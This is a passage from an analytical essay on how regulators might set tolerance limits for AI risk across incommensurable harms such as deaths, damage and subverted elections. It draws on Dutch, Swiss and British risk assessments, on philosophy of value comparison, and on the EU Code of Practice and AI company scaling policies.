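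The list of criteria has also grown from the original ten. The Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid's *Leidraad risicobeoordeling Geïntegreerde risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2019) has 17, and RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, now lists 18. The additions include the integrity of digital infrastructure and a sixth national interest, the international legal order, which has five criteria. If all 18 had equal weight, the international legal order would make up 28 percent of the total and physical safety 17 percent, down from 30 percent under the ten criteria. Adding criteria would by itself reduce the weight of deaths from 10 to 5.6 percent.

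People make the same mistake when they choose the weights themselves. In 1988 Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt found that people gave an attribute more total weight when the researchers split it into parts. A developer that listed phishing, ransomware, investment fraud and theft as separate harms, next to a single entry for loss of control, would probably end up with a scale dominated by financial harm. One precaution is to divide the weight between the main categories first, then within each category.

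### Vlek's critique and the British comparison

Vlek (2013), in *How Solid Is the Dutch (and the British) National Risk Assessment?*, criticised the Dutch method for weighing the criteria too rigidly, forcing comparisons between very different scenarios and leaving out stakeholders. He also found the rules for accepting a risk unclear and warned that assessments run by experts may pre-empt decisions that belong to politicians.

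Later Dutch assessments partly address the last point. The *National Risk Assessment of the Kingdom of the Netherlands 2022*, by the National Network of Safety and Security Analysts, covers more than 60 scenarios. It presents them from three perspectives and leaves policymakers to choose among them: the most likely scenarios, the most harmful, and those that rank high on both. The government still uses this assessment as part of its overall framework, according to its *Internationale veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030*. But experts still rate the scenarios, and the harm axis still combines very different harms before politicians see it.

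Britain's 2023 National Risk Register also combines scores. It rates each risk on seven dimensions, from human welfare to international order, and merges the ratings into one impact level from 1 to 5. It doesn't publish the seven ratings for each risk, so readers can't tell which harm produced the impact level or try other weights.

The register's illustrative thresholds imply a monetary value per death that rises with the scale of the harm. Level 2 starts at 9 deaths or tens of millions of pounds, which is about £1 million per death. Level 5 starts at just over 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds, which is about £10 million per death. The designers may have thought that large death tolls deserve extra weight, or the rise may simply reflect the choice of round numbers.

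### Are 1,000 deaths at once worse than 1,000 separate deaths?

The current Swiss analysis gives large disasters no extra weight, but an older one from the same civil protection office (BABS) did. That analysis, *KATARISK*, sorted events into five classes by who could cope with them, from everyday events that local responders can handle to national disasters that require help from abroad. BABS converted the expected yearly damage in each class into francs, then multiplied it by 1, 3, 10, 30 or 100, with the highest factor for national disasters.

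This scale aversion reversed the order of four natural hazards, as figures from BABS show.

| Hazard | Expected damage per year, million francs | With aversion factors |
|---|---|---|
| Thunderstorms | 374 | 1,209 |
| Storms | 297 | 1,304 |
| Floods | 275 | 2,560 |
| Earthquakes | 212 | 7,460 |

Earthquakes went from last to first because national disasters made up a quarter of their expected damage before weighting and 72 percent after. There is also the least evidence about these disasters. The office expected national disasters of all kinds to occur between a few times in 1,000 years and once in 100,000 years, and it extended its damage curves to the worst cases by reasoning about what could happen. The factor of 100 therefore multiplies the estimates that are likely to have the largest errors.

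Some regulators build scale aversion into a limit instead. HSE's limit for British accidents is one in 5,000 a year for 50 or more deaths. If the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for a million deaths is one in 100 million a year. The Dutch guideline for hazardous industrial sites cuts the tolerable frequency a hundredfold for every tenfold rise in deaths. Extending HSE's limit at that steeper rate gives one in 2 trillion a year for a million deaths. No developer could show that an AI system met such a limit, so in practice it would ban any system with a credible route to a disaster of that size.

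The Dutch national assessment, by contrast, gives large losses less weight per euro. Each cost class is ten times the one below it in euros but only three times in score, so a loss 100 times as large counts nine times as much. Readers can't see this weighting in the ranking.

BABS gives several reasons for giving disasters extra weight. Disasters overwhelm responders, and they can destroy the system they hit. About half of American firms struck by a major fire, for example, disappeared within two years. Disasters can also change policy far out of proportion to the deaths they cause. The 1986 chemical fire at Schweizerhalle killed nobody but badly polluted the Rhine, and led to extensive new Swiss rules on major accidents. A higher weight also leaves a margin for error, since the probabilities and consequences of disasters are uncertain.

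Most of these reasons concern further harm that follows from a large event. An assessor who estimates the extra deaths in overwhelmed hospitals and then multiplies by 10 counts the same harm twice. A margin for uncertainty is easier to check if the assessor adds it to the probability.

Scale aversion can also lead to more deaths. Suppose a regulator has the money for only one of two measures: removing a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people, or preventing five separate deaths a year. The accident causes one expected death a year. If scale aversion multiplies that by 10, it counts as ten deaths, so the regulator chooses to prevent the accident. On average, four more people die each year than if it had prevented the separate deaths.

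Keeney showed in 1980 that distributing risk more fairly can increase the chance of a larger accident. If one worker faces certain death and another is safe, exactly one person dies. If the two instead face independent risks of 50 percent each, which many people would find fairer, the expected number of deaths is still one, but there is a 25 percent chance that both die.

These objections are strong for accidents from which society can recover, and the London Underground survey suggests that many passengers would agree with them. They are weaker for events large enough to cause further harm. A million deaths in a month could stop hospitals, food supplies and government at once, while the same number spread over decades would not. It is better to estimate that collapse as a separate harm than to hide it in a weighting factor. If nobody can estimate it, a stricter limit on very large events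 is a reasonable substitute.

### Whose weights should count?

Different groups weight harms differently. In 1979 Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein reported how groups of Americans ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Students and members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first, while experts put it 20th. The experts' ratings closely followed yearly deaths, whereas the other groups also seemed to consider how bad a disaster could be. The disagreement was partly about scale aversion, so better information about yearly deaths wouldn't settle it.

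Experts are the right people to estimate how many deaths an attack would cause, but their knowledge gives them no special authority to decide how many deaths are as bad as a subverted election. BABS likewise described its own prices and aversion factors as value judgments that cannot be right or wrong, and said that those responsible and those affected have to agree on them.

Surveys can show how the public weighs different harms. Populytics and RIVM asked 2,000 Dutch adults to choose between the social effects of different coronavirus policies. In a similar Dutch experiment in 2020, Caspar Chorus, Erlend Dancke Sandorf and Niek Mouter found that the average respondent would accept a lasting loss of more than 15 percent of net income for 77 households to avoid one death. If each household lost €6,000 a year for five years, that would be about €2.3 million per death, well below the official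 American value. In such questions, each harm has a definite range, as swing weights require. But an average hides disagreement, and few respondents have thought about unfamiliar harms such as loss of control over AI.

Elected bodies have the best claim to set the weights, because voters can remove them and they can consider reasons as well as preferences. They don't always do so carefully. California's legislators doubled the dollars per death implied by their AI law, apparently without meaning to. Politicians can also misjudge the public. According to *Nieuwe perspectieven bij het omgaan met risico's en verantwoordelijkheden* (2012), from a Dutch programme on risk and responsibility, citizens are much more level-headed about risk than officials and elected representatives believe.

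A sensible division of labour is for experts to estimate the harms, for surveys to measure which trade-offs between harms people would accept, and for a legislature to set the weights and publish the exchange rates between harms that they imply. Developers should have no vote on the weights, since a lower weight on the harms their systems cause would let them release those systems sooner.

Even a careful legislature may put too little weight on harms that fall on a minority, or on people abroad who cannot vote. People exposed to a risk know things about it that others don't, so consulting them improves the weights, but the majority can still outvote them. A separate cap on the risk to any one person would protect them whatever weights the majority chose.

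## Are some harms impossible to place on a common scale?

A legislature that assigns one weight to subverted elections and another to deaths assumes that some number of deaths is as bad as one subverted election. Some philosophers doubt that any such number exists. Their doubts involve three claims that people often confuse: that two harms have no common unit, that neither ranks above the other, and that trading one for the other is wrong regardless of how they rank.

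Harms that share no unit are incommensurable. *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (Chang, 2013) recounts the term's origin in geometry, where the Pythagoreans found that no ratio of whole numbers could relate the side of a square to its diagonal. No unit of length fits exactly into both, yet the diagonal is plainly longer. Similarly, a regulator with no common unit for deaths and self-government can still be sure that a permanent dictatorship is worse than one death. Mathematicians later put both lengths on a single scale of real numbers, so there may also be a common scale for harms that nobody has found yet.

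Harms are incomparable if neither is worse than the other and they are not equally bad. This is a bigger problem for a tolerance criterion than the lack of a common unit, because testing an event against the severity threshold S requires only a ranking, and incomparable harms can't be ranked. An event that is incomparable with S is not at least as bad as S, so it passes. But it isn't less bad than S either, so nobody can justify letting it pass by saying it is milder. Chang adds that harms are only ever comparable or incomparable in some respect. For example, a blackout and a subverted election are easy to rank by lost output but hard to rank by how bad they are overall.

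An exchange can also be wrong when the ranking is clear. A voter may prefer $1,000 to her vote, but most democracies forbid the sale. The philosopher Joseph Raz observed that most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. He thought that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of being a companion, not a judgment that companionship is worth more. Chang replies that people who would not sell a friendship would gladly pay for one, so they do seem to rank friendship higher. That is a good reply to the claim that no ranking exists, but it doesn't show that selling a friendship is acceptable.

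### The small-improvement argument

The main argument for incomparability starts from two outcomes that nobody can rank. Suppose officials know the facts and have thought carefully about them, but still cannot rank an accident that kills 10,000 people against a subverted election that leaves their country under an unelected government for four years.

1. Neither outcome is worse than the other.
2. An accident that kills 9,900 people is less bad than one that kills 10,000.
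3. The accident that kills 9,900 is still not less bad than the subverted election.
4. If the original two outcomes were equally bad, anything less bad than one would be less bad than the other, and step 3 would be false.
5. The original two outcomes are therefore not equally bad, and neither is worse.

Two equal weights on a balance behave differently, because taking a gram from one side tips it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, an early version of the argument, about preferences, comes from Howard Raiffa, who later helped write the standard account of adding weighted scores. The problem can also occur within a single kind of harm. In *Value Incommensurability*, Andersson and Herlitz mention the question of whether deafness reduces a person's health more than being unable to speak. Disability weights assign a number to each condition, but these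 numbers may be more exact than anything people believe about the conditions.

Steps 1 and 3 are the weak points, because the officials know only that neither outcome *seems* worse. Philosophers disagree about why it seems that way.

### Four explanations and what they mean for a limit

Suppose the officials are sure that the subverted election is worse than 5,000 deaths and less bad than 50,000, but can't rank it against any number in between. Of the two invented systems compared earlier, System A was worse than System B only if a subverted election was at least as bad as 15,000 deaths. That number lies inside the gap, so the officials can't rank the systems. They can still tell that both fail the limit of $100 million in expected yearly harm. System B fails it however bad a subverted election is, and System A fails it if the election is worse than 3,000 deaths, which the officials are sure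 of, whatever explains the gap.

Raz accepted the officials' judgment at face value. On his view the outcomes are incomparable, and good reasons support either choice. A regulator may set the limit anywhere inside the gap but can't claim that the evidence required that figure. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, whether a choice is justified depends on the standard it has to meet. A choice inside the gap is justified if it only has to be no worse than the alternatives, but not if it has to be at least as good as them.

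Chang agrees that neither outcome is worse and that they aren't equal, but she thinks they can still be compared. She calls them "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Her argument can be adapted to this case. An accident that kills ten people is clearly less bad than the subverted election, so the two are comparable. One more death can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so if we add deaths one at a time, an accident that kills 10,000 people must be comparable with the election too. Critics suspect that this argument has the same flaw as the argument that there are no heaps of sand because adding one grain never seems to make a heap.

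Chang's *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* argues that someone who faces options on a par can commit to one of them and so create a reason to choose it. She writes about individuals, but a country could similarly commit to protecting elections first. It could then set a stricter limit on election risk than its neighbour without either country making a mistake.

Broome argues in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* that "worse" is vague, as "red" is. If so, every rate between 5,000 and 50,000 deaths per election is an acceptable way to make the word precise, and a ranking definitely holds only if it holds at all of them. A regulator can check a ranking by running the calculation at both ends of the range. Broome once relied on a general principle that would rule out every alternative to vagueness, but he now accepts a counterexample to it. Chang objects that a decree can settle a vague question but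 not this one. A law defining "bald" as having fewer than 10,000 hairs would leave nothing to dispute, but people could still ask whether a law was right to declare one election equal to 10,000 deaths.

The remaining possibility is that an exact rate exists but nobody knows it. Regulators could then average over its possible values, weighted by probability. If 5,000 and 50,000 deaths were equally likely, the average would be 27,500 and System A would be worse. On the other three views, no exact rate exists, so there is nothing to average. It is also hard to believe that a subverted election is exactly as bad as, say, 21,347 deaths and that people just have no way to find this out.

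Broome and Chang's disagreement matters most when a regulator decides repeatedly. Suppose a regulator has to allow one of two equally likely events and chooses a subverted election over an accident that kills 9,900 people. A year later, it swaps the election risk for an equal risk of an accident that kills 10,000. Each decision looks defensible, yet the country ends up with a worse risk than the one the regulator first refused. Broome's explanation is that at least one decision was wrong, whatever the precise exchange rate between subverted elections and deaths. The first was wrong if a subverted election is worse than 9,900 deaths, and the second was wrong if it is less bad than 10,000. Chang accepts such losses in exchange for the freedom to change direction in life. That is reasonable for someone who switches careers, but in this case the loss could be 100 other people's lives.

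Risk creates another puzzle, which the philosopher Caspar Hare described in 2010. Suppose a coin toss decides which harm occurs.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 9,900 deaths | Subverted election, one month shorter |
| Policy Y | Subverted election | 10,000 deaths |

Policy X looks better because it gives the same chances of slightly milder harms, but whichever way the coin falls, its outcome is incomparable with Policy Y's. Hare would still choose X. Limits on the chance of each harm also favour X, because they depend on how likely the harm is, not on which side of the coin produces it.

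### Can enough small harms outweigh a death?

A separate objection is to adding up harms across people. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped under equipment at a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thought the rescuers should not wait for the match to end, however many people were watching. Many people similarly believe that no number of headaches outweighs a death, though enough cases of paralysis might. Frances Kamm is stricter and doubts that even paraplegia should be weighed against a life.

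Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turned this into a rule. A person's claim to help is stronger the more she stands to gain and the worse off she would otherwise be. The rule adds up only the claims that are strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. To test whether a claim counts, Voorhoeve imagines that the person with the smaller problem must choose between solving it and saving a stranger's life. Her claim is irrelevant if she would have to save the stranger even when giving her own interests as much weight as morality allows.

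Voorhoeve (2018), in *Healthy Nails versus Long Lives*, suggests that nobody has to give up more than a few months of healthy life to save a young stranger, which would put the threshold at or below 0.33 DALYs. Six months of moderate depression is 0.198 DALYs, so at a threshold of 0.33, the 100,000 such episodes that earlier equalled 336 deaths among young adults would not count at all against a single death. A user's depression would still count if it lasted for years.

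The same episodes would count in full if no one's life were at stake. A harm's weight then depends on what it is compared with, so no fixed exchange rate can represent it.

Public support for the rule is uncertain, and Voorhoeve calls the survey evidence low-quality. He looked for people who believe both that no number of small harms can outweigh the gravest harm and that enough large harms can. These people made up 36 percent of 42 American students, 64 percent of 532 people in a self-selected, mostly philosophical sample, and about 20 percent of 827 members of the public. The last survey compared paralysis of a foot with quadriplegia, which is a harder test of the rule than comparing headaches with death.

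Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argues that enough headaches can be worse than one death. Enough mutilations are worse than one death, enough slightly lesser injuries are worse than those mutilations, and so on down through broken ankles and sprains to headaches. Anyone who accepts every step, and accepts that "worse than" carries over from one step to the next, has to accept the conclusion. Someone who rejects it may end up with circular judgments: a million broken legs are worse than one death, ten billion headaches are worse than a million broken legs, and one death is worse than ten billion headaches. A regulator could not use such judgments to say which of three systems was worst. Incomparability is one way to avoid the conclusion, because the argument fails if at some step the larger number of milder harms is not worse.

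Norcross also points to everyday practice. Few Americans think their government must impose a national speed limit of 50 miles per hour, although it would save many lives and the main loss would be convenience. He considers several ways this might differ from killing someone to cure headaches. The victims are unknown, but a governor who bombed a city would be no less guilty for not knowing who was in it. Voters chose the speed limits, but only about 39 percent of eligible voters voted in the 1994 congressional elections, and children couldn't vote. Drivers accept the risk, but pollution from the extra fuel burned at higher speeds also kills people who never go near a car.

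*Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998) makes a later argument based on risk. Most people would take a one in a million chance of death to avoid a day-long headache, for instance by driving to a pharmacy. If five million people each took that chance, about five would die, which is worse than one death. One death therefore seems less bad than five million day-long headaches.

According to *On Limited Aggregation*, Michael Otsuka uses Kamm's principle to deny that many people's small risks of death add up to something that outweighs certain, serious harm to one person. This rule would be alarming for AI, because a system that exposed a billion people to a 1 in 10 million chance of death would kill about 100 of them, though each person's complaint would be tiny. Most users of a popular AI system face risks of this kind, so a limit on expected deaths has to add them up. The case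 against adding is much stronger when the harms are small, as when Britain's railways count a thousand bruises as equal to one death.

### Is outrage at a price evidence?

Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied how people react to taboo trade-offs between sacred values and money. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), they asked participants to judge ordinary markets, such as those for food and house cleaning, and markets in things like votes and human organs. The second kind outraged most participants, who wanted to ban such markets, though libertarians minded less.

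Another experiment described a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. In a second version, he had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only liver. The researchers also varied what he chose and whether he found the choice quick and easy or slow and difficult. Participants respected him for agonising over the two boys, but thought less of him for agonising when the choice was between a boy and money, even if he saved the boy.

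The participants ranked the boy above the $1 million without hesitation, so their reactions are poor evidence that life and money can't be ranked. The reactions fit Raz's view better, since people seem to treat even considering the exchange as a betrayal. But the outrage may partly reflect the story's framing. A hospital can save other patients with $1 million, and an administrator who never thinks about those patients isn't obviously more admirable than one who does. Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner also found in 2000 that many people who called a value absolute changed their minds after looking for counterexamples, or accepted trade-offs when the harm was small and unlikely enough.

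Outrage still affects what companies disclose. Law professor W. Kip Viscusi gave mock jurors cases in which a company had decided against a safety improvement. They tended to punish companies that had first compared its cost with the value of the lives at risk, and using a higher value per life didn't protect a company from a larger penalty. An AI developer could reasonably fear that publishing an exchange rate between harms would cost it more in court than never working one out.

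### Does every decision imply an exchange rate?

Defenders of a common metric reply that every decision to accept a risk implies an exchange rate, so refusing to state the rate only hides it. *Pricelessness and Life* (Keating, 2005) traces this idea in accident law to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. In Calabresi's account, the law upholds the ideal that life is beyond price but still accepts deaths for the sake of mere convenience.

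A single decision shows at most an upper or lower limit on the value someone places on a life. Vox described a 2004 study of an American law that allowed higher speed limits. Driving speeds rose by about two miles per hour and fatality rates by about 35 percent, and the time saved was worth the deaths only if a life was worth $1.54 million or less. If officials had made that comparison when they raised a limit, their decision would show that they valued a life at no more than $1.54 million. If they had never considered the deaths, it would not show how much they valued a life.

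Several choices can narrow the range if they are consistent. If a company rejects a safeguard that costs $12.5 million per death prevented and buys one that costs $8 million, its rate lies between the two. Governments are rarely this consistent. In 1995 Tammy Tengs and colleagues compared more than 500 American life-saving measures and found that the cost per year of life saved ran from below zero, for measures that saved money overall, to over $10 billion, a spread that no single rate could explain. But defenders of explicit rates can fairly use the same data, because Tengs and John Graham calculated in 1996 that moving money to the most cost-effective measures could prevent about 60,000 more deaths a year at no extra cost.

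Decisions made under separate duties may not involve an exchange rate between harms. Britain's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people is one in 5,000 a year. Suppose an election authority set the same limit for subverted elections. Comparing the limits would suggest that a subverted election is as bad as 50 deaths, but nobody weighed one against the other. The safety regulator may have based its limit on what factories could achieve, and the election authority on what voters were entitled to. Similarly, a doctor who respects a patient's refusal of life-saving treatment isn't measuring the value of consent in lives.

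Duties that draw on the same budget compete with each other. If a government can move $10 million from election security to pandemic defence, keeping it in election security means accepting some extra deaths in exchange for some extra protection of elections. Defenders of a common scale are right that someone should then work out how many deaths. But the result describes one choice at the margin, and it doesn't show that the choice was correct or that the same trade-off rate would apply to the loss of democracy altogether.

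Cass Sunstein reached a similar position in *Incommensurability and Valuation in Law* (1994). He called goods incommensurable when putting them on one metric would distort people's considered judgments about what those goods are. People value things in different ways as well as to different degrees. They may love something, respect it or value it for its use. Sunstein didn't conclude that officials can't choose between such goods or give reasons for their choices. From 2009 to 2012, he ran the White House office that reviews agencies' cost-benefit analyses. Courts already award money for losses they don't regard as equivalent to it. When judges award parents $2 million for a child's death, they don't assume that the parents would have accepted that sum in exchange for the child's life.

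Refusing to state a rate can also be a way to avoid a hard decision. In 2006 a Dutch advisory council proposed paying up to €80,000 per DALY for fatal illnesses and proportionally less for milder ones. Voorhoeve reports that the government at first rejected the plan, in line with the idea that "life is priceless". Hospitals still had limited budgets, so some patients went without treatment under unstated rules. A later government accepted the outline of the plan in 2012.

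Few people have applied these arguments to limits on AI risk. Anterola and colleagues refused to convert casualties into dollars, and Ziosi and colleagues warned about single scores, because they considered the numbers unreliable, not because they thought the harms had no ranking. Chang came closer in *Human in the Loop!* (2024), an essay on how AI systems should make decisions. She argues that designers wrongly assume one option must always be at least as good as the other, and that a system facing a hard choice should leave it to a person. Software that scores risks could follow the same rule by flagging any event that falls inside the gap instead of ranking it.

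## How can tolerance limits be set without a single metric?

A regulator can set limits without knowing how many deaths are as bad as a subverted election. The simplest method is to give each kind of harm its own limit, as in this invented example.

| | Limit | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Expected damage per year | $100 million | $50 million | $200 million |
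| Yearly chance of a subverted national election | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

System A fails the limits on deaths and elections, and system B fails the limit on damage, so each developer knows what to fix. The limits don't show which system is worse, but a tolerance criterion only has to establish whether each system passes.

### What separate limits cost

A system can stay just under every limit and still do a lot of harm. System C passes because it is within each limit, with 0.9 expected deaths and $90 million of damage a year and a 1 in 5,500 chance of a subverted election. System D causes 1.1 expected deaths and no other harm, but fails because it exceeds the limit on deaths. If a death is valued at $10 million and a subverted election at $100 billion, C's expected cost is about $117 million and D's is $11 million. These results look wrong at almost any exchange rate between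 harms. Even if subverted elections were given no value, D would be worse than C only if a death were valued at more than $450 million.

Small chances of disaster accumulate in the same way. If the limits allow each of ten kinds of harm a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a severe event, the yearly chance of at least one severe event can be as high as 1 in 100. A regulator can prevent this by setting a limit on the overall chance and then dividing it among the kinds of harm. To keep the overall chance at or below 1 in 1,000 with five kinds of harm, the limits could be 1 in 5,000 each, or any unequal set that adds up to 1 in 1,000. This works even if one disaster makes another more likely, because the chance of at least one event is never more than the sum of the separate chances. But the method treats every event above its severity threshold as equally serious, no matter how far above the threshold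 it is.

Splitting a category loosens the limits. Suppose that half of System B's $200 million of damage comes from fraud and half from ransomware. If the regulator replaces the $100 million damage limit with a $100 million limit for each, B passes every test without becoming any safer. Developers who write their own list of categories therefore have a reason to split them. Two limits of $50 million would keep the original total, but a system that causes $60 million of fraud and no ransomware damage would fail. A single limit is better where harms already share a unit.

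Separate limits can also direct money to where it prevents fewer deaths. Suppose a regulator allows 1 expected death a year from weapons and 10 from self-harm, and a system causes 1.2 and 10. Its developer has $20 million, which could prevent either 0.2 weapons deaths or 4 self-harm deaths a year. The separate limits require the developer to spend all of it on preventing the 0.2 weapons deaths. Under a single limit of 11 deaths, the developer could comply by spending $1 million on self-harm, and spending the other $19 million there too would prevent another 3.8 deaths a year. The regulator might still have a good reason for a strict weapons limit, for instance if the 1.2 expected deaths come from a small chance of an enormous attack.

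### An absolute bar on one kind of harm

Some regulators might accept trade-offs between deaths and money but refuse to trade harm to elections against either. They could prohibit risks to elections and set a combined limit for all other harms.

A ban on any election risk would exclude both A and B, and probably every model that writes persuasive text. The ban therefore needs a probability threshold, such as 1 in 5,000. A's risk is above that threshold, so A is excluded however few deaths it causes. B's risk is below it, but B's deaths and damage total $205 million a year at $10 million per death, which exceeds a combined limit of $100 million. B's developer could comply by preventing $105 million of damage a year, but A's developer would have to reduce the election risk.

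The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith showed in 2006 that absolute rules with a probability threshold can contradict themselves. Suppose two models each have a 1 in 6,000 chance of subverting an election, which gives them a combined chance of about 1 in 3,000. A rule with a threshold between those figures would allow either model alone but forbid both together. A regulator can avoid the contradiction by applying the threshold to all systems together, but then has to decide how much of the permitted risk each developer gets.

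Absolute priority is even harder to defend as a way of ranking systems. System A's higher election risk would make it rank as worse than system B, even if the difference in that risk were only one in a billion and B killed a million people a year.

Absolute bans work better for conduct than for outcomes. The EU's AI Act bans certain kinds of social scoring, and a company can comply by not doing them. But no developer can guarantee that nobody will ever use its model to subvert an election.

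### Ruling out what is worse on every count

A regulator can avoid exchange rates by rejecting a system only if another is at least as good on every kind of harm and better on at least one. This rule rejects neither A nor B, because A causes more deaths and poses a higher election risk, while B causes more damage. It would reject a system with 3 expected deaths, $60 million of damage and a 1 in 500 election risk, since A is better on all three.

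When the rule can rank two systems, the ranking is hard to dispute, but a longer list of harms makes a ranking less likely. If a coin toss decided which system was worse on each harm, one system would be worse on all three harms in a quarter of cases. With ten harms, as in the MIT table, that would happen in only 1 case in 512. In practice, a more capable model often poses more of every risk, so clear rankings are probably more common than that.

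The rule also sets no limit by itself, since it doesn't rule out a terrible system if every alternative is slightly worse in one respect. It needs a fixed reference system. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lets a developer skip a six-monthly reassessment if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for each identified systemic risk. If A were the reference, B wouldn't qualify, because it does more damage. How strict such a test is depends on how safe the reference model is.

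### Outranking and vetoes

Outranking methods compare options in pairs, using a weighted vote across the kinds of harm. The best-known family is ELECTRE, which Bernard Roy introduced in 1968. To test whether option B is at least as acceptable as option A, an analyst adds up the weights of the harms on which B does no worse than A. B passes if the total reaches a chosen majority and there is no veto, which applies if B is much worse than A on any single harm.

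Suppose deaths count for 40 percent of the vote, elections for 35 percent and damage for 25 percent, and a system needs 70 percent to outrank another. B is better on deaths and elections, which gives it 75 percent. But if an extra $125 million of damage is enough for a veto, B can't outrank A, because its damage is $150 million higher. A can't outrank B either, because it has only 25 percent. If the veto threshold were $175 million, B would outrank A.

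A later version, ELECTRE TRI, suits tolerance limits better because analysts compare each option with fixed standards instead of with other options. Suppose the standard is the three limits in the table at the start of this section. System A meets only the damage limit, so it gets 25 percent of the votes and fails. System B meets the limits for deaths and elections, so it gets 75 percent. It exceeds the damage limit by $100 million, which is too little for a veto, so it passes, although it fails when each limit is applied separately. System D still fails because it misses the deaths limit by a tenth of a death and so gets only 60 percent of the votes.

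The voting weights aren't exchange rates, because a harm's vote counts the same whether one system is slightly or vastly better. Some versions of ELECTRE soften this by giving partial votes for small differences. The veto is a bigger problem. A $125 million veto would block B even if A killed 1,000 more people a year, so the method still makes a drastic judgment about deaths and money, which it is supposed to avoid.

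Comparing systems with each other can also produce circular rankings. In the example below, three harms have equal votes and decisions require a two-thirds majority. The systems are ranked from least to most harmful.

| | Least harmful | Middle | Most harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | X | Y | Z |
| Damage | Z | X | Y |
| Elections | Y | Z | X |

System X does better than system Y on deaths and damage, Y does better than Z on deaths and elections, and Z does better than X on damage and elections. Each system does worse than another on two of the three harms, so a regulator who had to ban the worst system could not identify it from these comparisons. Comparing each system with a fixed limit avoids this problem.

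### A range of exchange rates

Regulators can instead use a range of exchange rates that covers reasonable disagreement and act only on conclusions that hold at every rate in it. The table shows the results for the two systems at $10 million per death.

| Value of avoiding one subverted election | Expected yearly cost of A | Expected yearly cost of B | Worse system |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $90 million | $207 million | B |
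| $100 billion | $170 million | $215 million | B |
| $150 billion | $220 million | $220 million | Neither |
| $200 billion | $270 million | $225 million | A |
| $500 billion | $570 million | $255 million | A |

B is worse than A at any value below $150 billion, and A is worse at any value above it. If the range runs from $20 billion to $120 billion, the regulator can rank B as worse without choosing a value. If it runs from $80 billion to $300 billion, the regulator can't yet rank them, but knows this is because of disagreement over whether the value is above or below $150 billion.

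The difference between the costs of A and B changes linearly with each rate, so only the ends of each range need checking. Two uncertain rates give four combinations of ends. Suppose a death counts for $2 million to $15 million and an election for $20 billion to $120 billion. A looks worst compared with B when both rates are at their highest, but even then A costs $200 million and B costs $219.5 million, so B is worse throughout both ranges.

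Under this method, a limit on the total can give a verdict of pass, fail or undecided. With a limit of $100 million, $10 million per death and $20 billion to $120 billion per election, B fails at every value. A's total is between $90 million and $190 million, so it passes at some values and fails at others, which makes it undecided. If the regulator rejects undecided cases, the verdicts are the same as under a single metric with every rate at the top of its range. If it accepts them, they are the same as with every rate at the bottom. Whoever sets the ends of the range and the rule for undecided cases therefore has as much influence as someone who sets a single rate.

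A wide range of estimates is more useful for applying a limit than for ranking. The estimates based on lost income vary almost a thousandfold, which is too much to rank A and B. But B exceeds the $100 million limit at every estimate in that range, because its financial damage alone is twice the limit.

### What AI governance does now

Current AI rules mostly treat each kind of risk separately. The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) requires signatories to set acceptance criteria for each systemic risk they identify. Four risks are compulsory: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each, a company must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

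The code also requires signatories to determine whether "the overall systemic risk" is acceptable and to justify how their criteria ensure this. It doesn't specify how to combine the risks. A company may describe one risk as "critical" and another as a range of probabilities and amounts in euros, and nobody can add those together.

Summaries of the code differ on whether a company must judge its total risk as well as each separate risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) refers to "individual and aggregate systemic risks". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a process that repeats until risk is acceptable "across all identified risks", which might mean only that each risk passes its own test. The code's text fits the first reading better, because it mentions overall risk, which would be unnecessary if passing every separate test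 were enough. Even so, a company that only asserts that its total risk is acceptable gives officials no figure to check.

The 2025 text still seems to apply as of December 2026, since the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in late October, interprets one of its commitments under the original numbering. The Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026, but as Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, it is enforcing standards that companies still partly define. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make companies' choices visible without dictating them. How a company combines its risks would be a good choice to include in that taxonomy.

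OpenAI's governance framework has three tiers each for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control, and the company reviews them category by category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. The tiers describe what a model can do, not how much harm it would cause. In the third cyber tier, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. In the third CBRN tier, it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Being in the same tier doesn't mean the two are equally bad. OpenAI lists no tiers for harmful manipulation, which includes election interference, and calls its approach there exploratory. The risk that decides whether A or B is worse would therefore have no threshold.

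Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also sets separate thresholds for known and novel chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It goes further than OpenAI's framework by promising regular public reports with an "overall risk assessment" and an explanation of whether the benefits justify the risks. But it sets no limit on overall risk and gives no method for calculating it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses phrases such as "low" and "very unlikely" for its main claims about misalignment. Such phrases can support a judgment about one threat but can't be added to a judgment about another.

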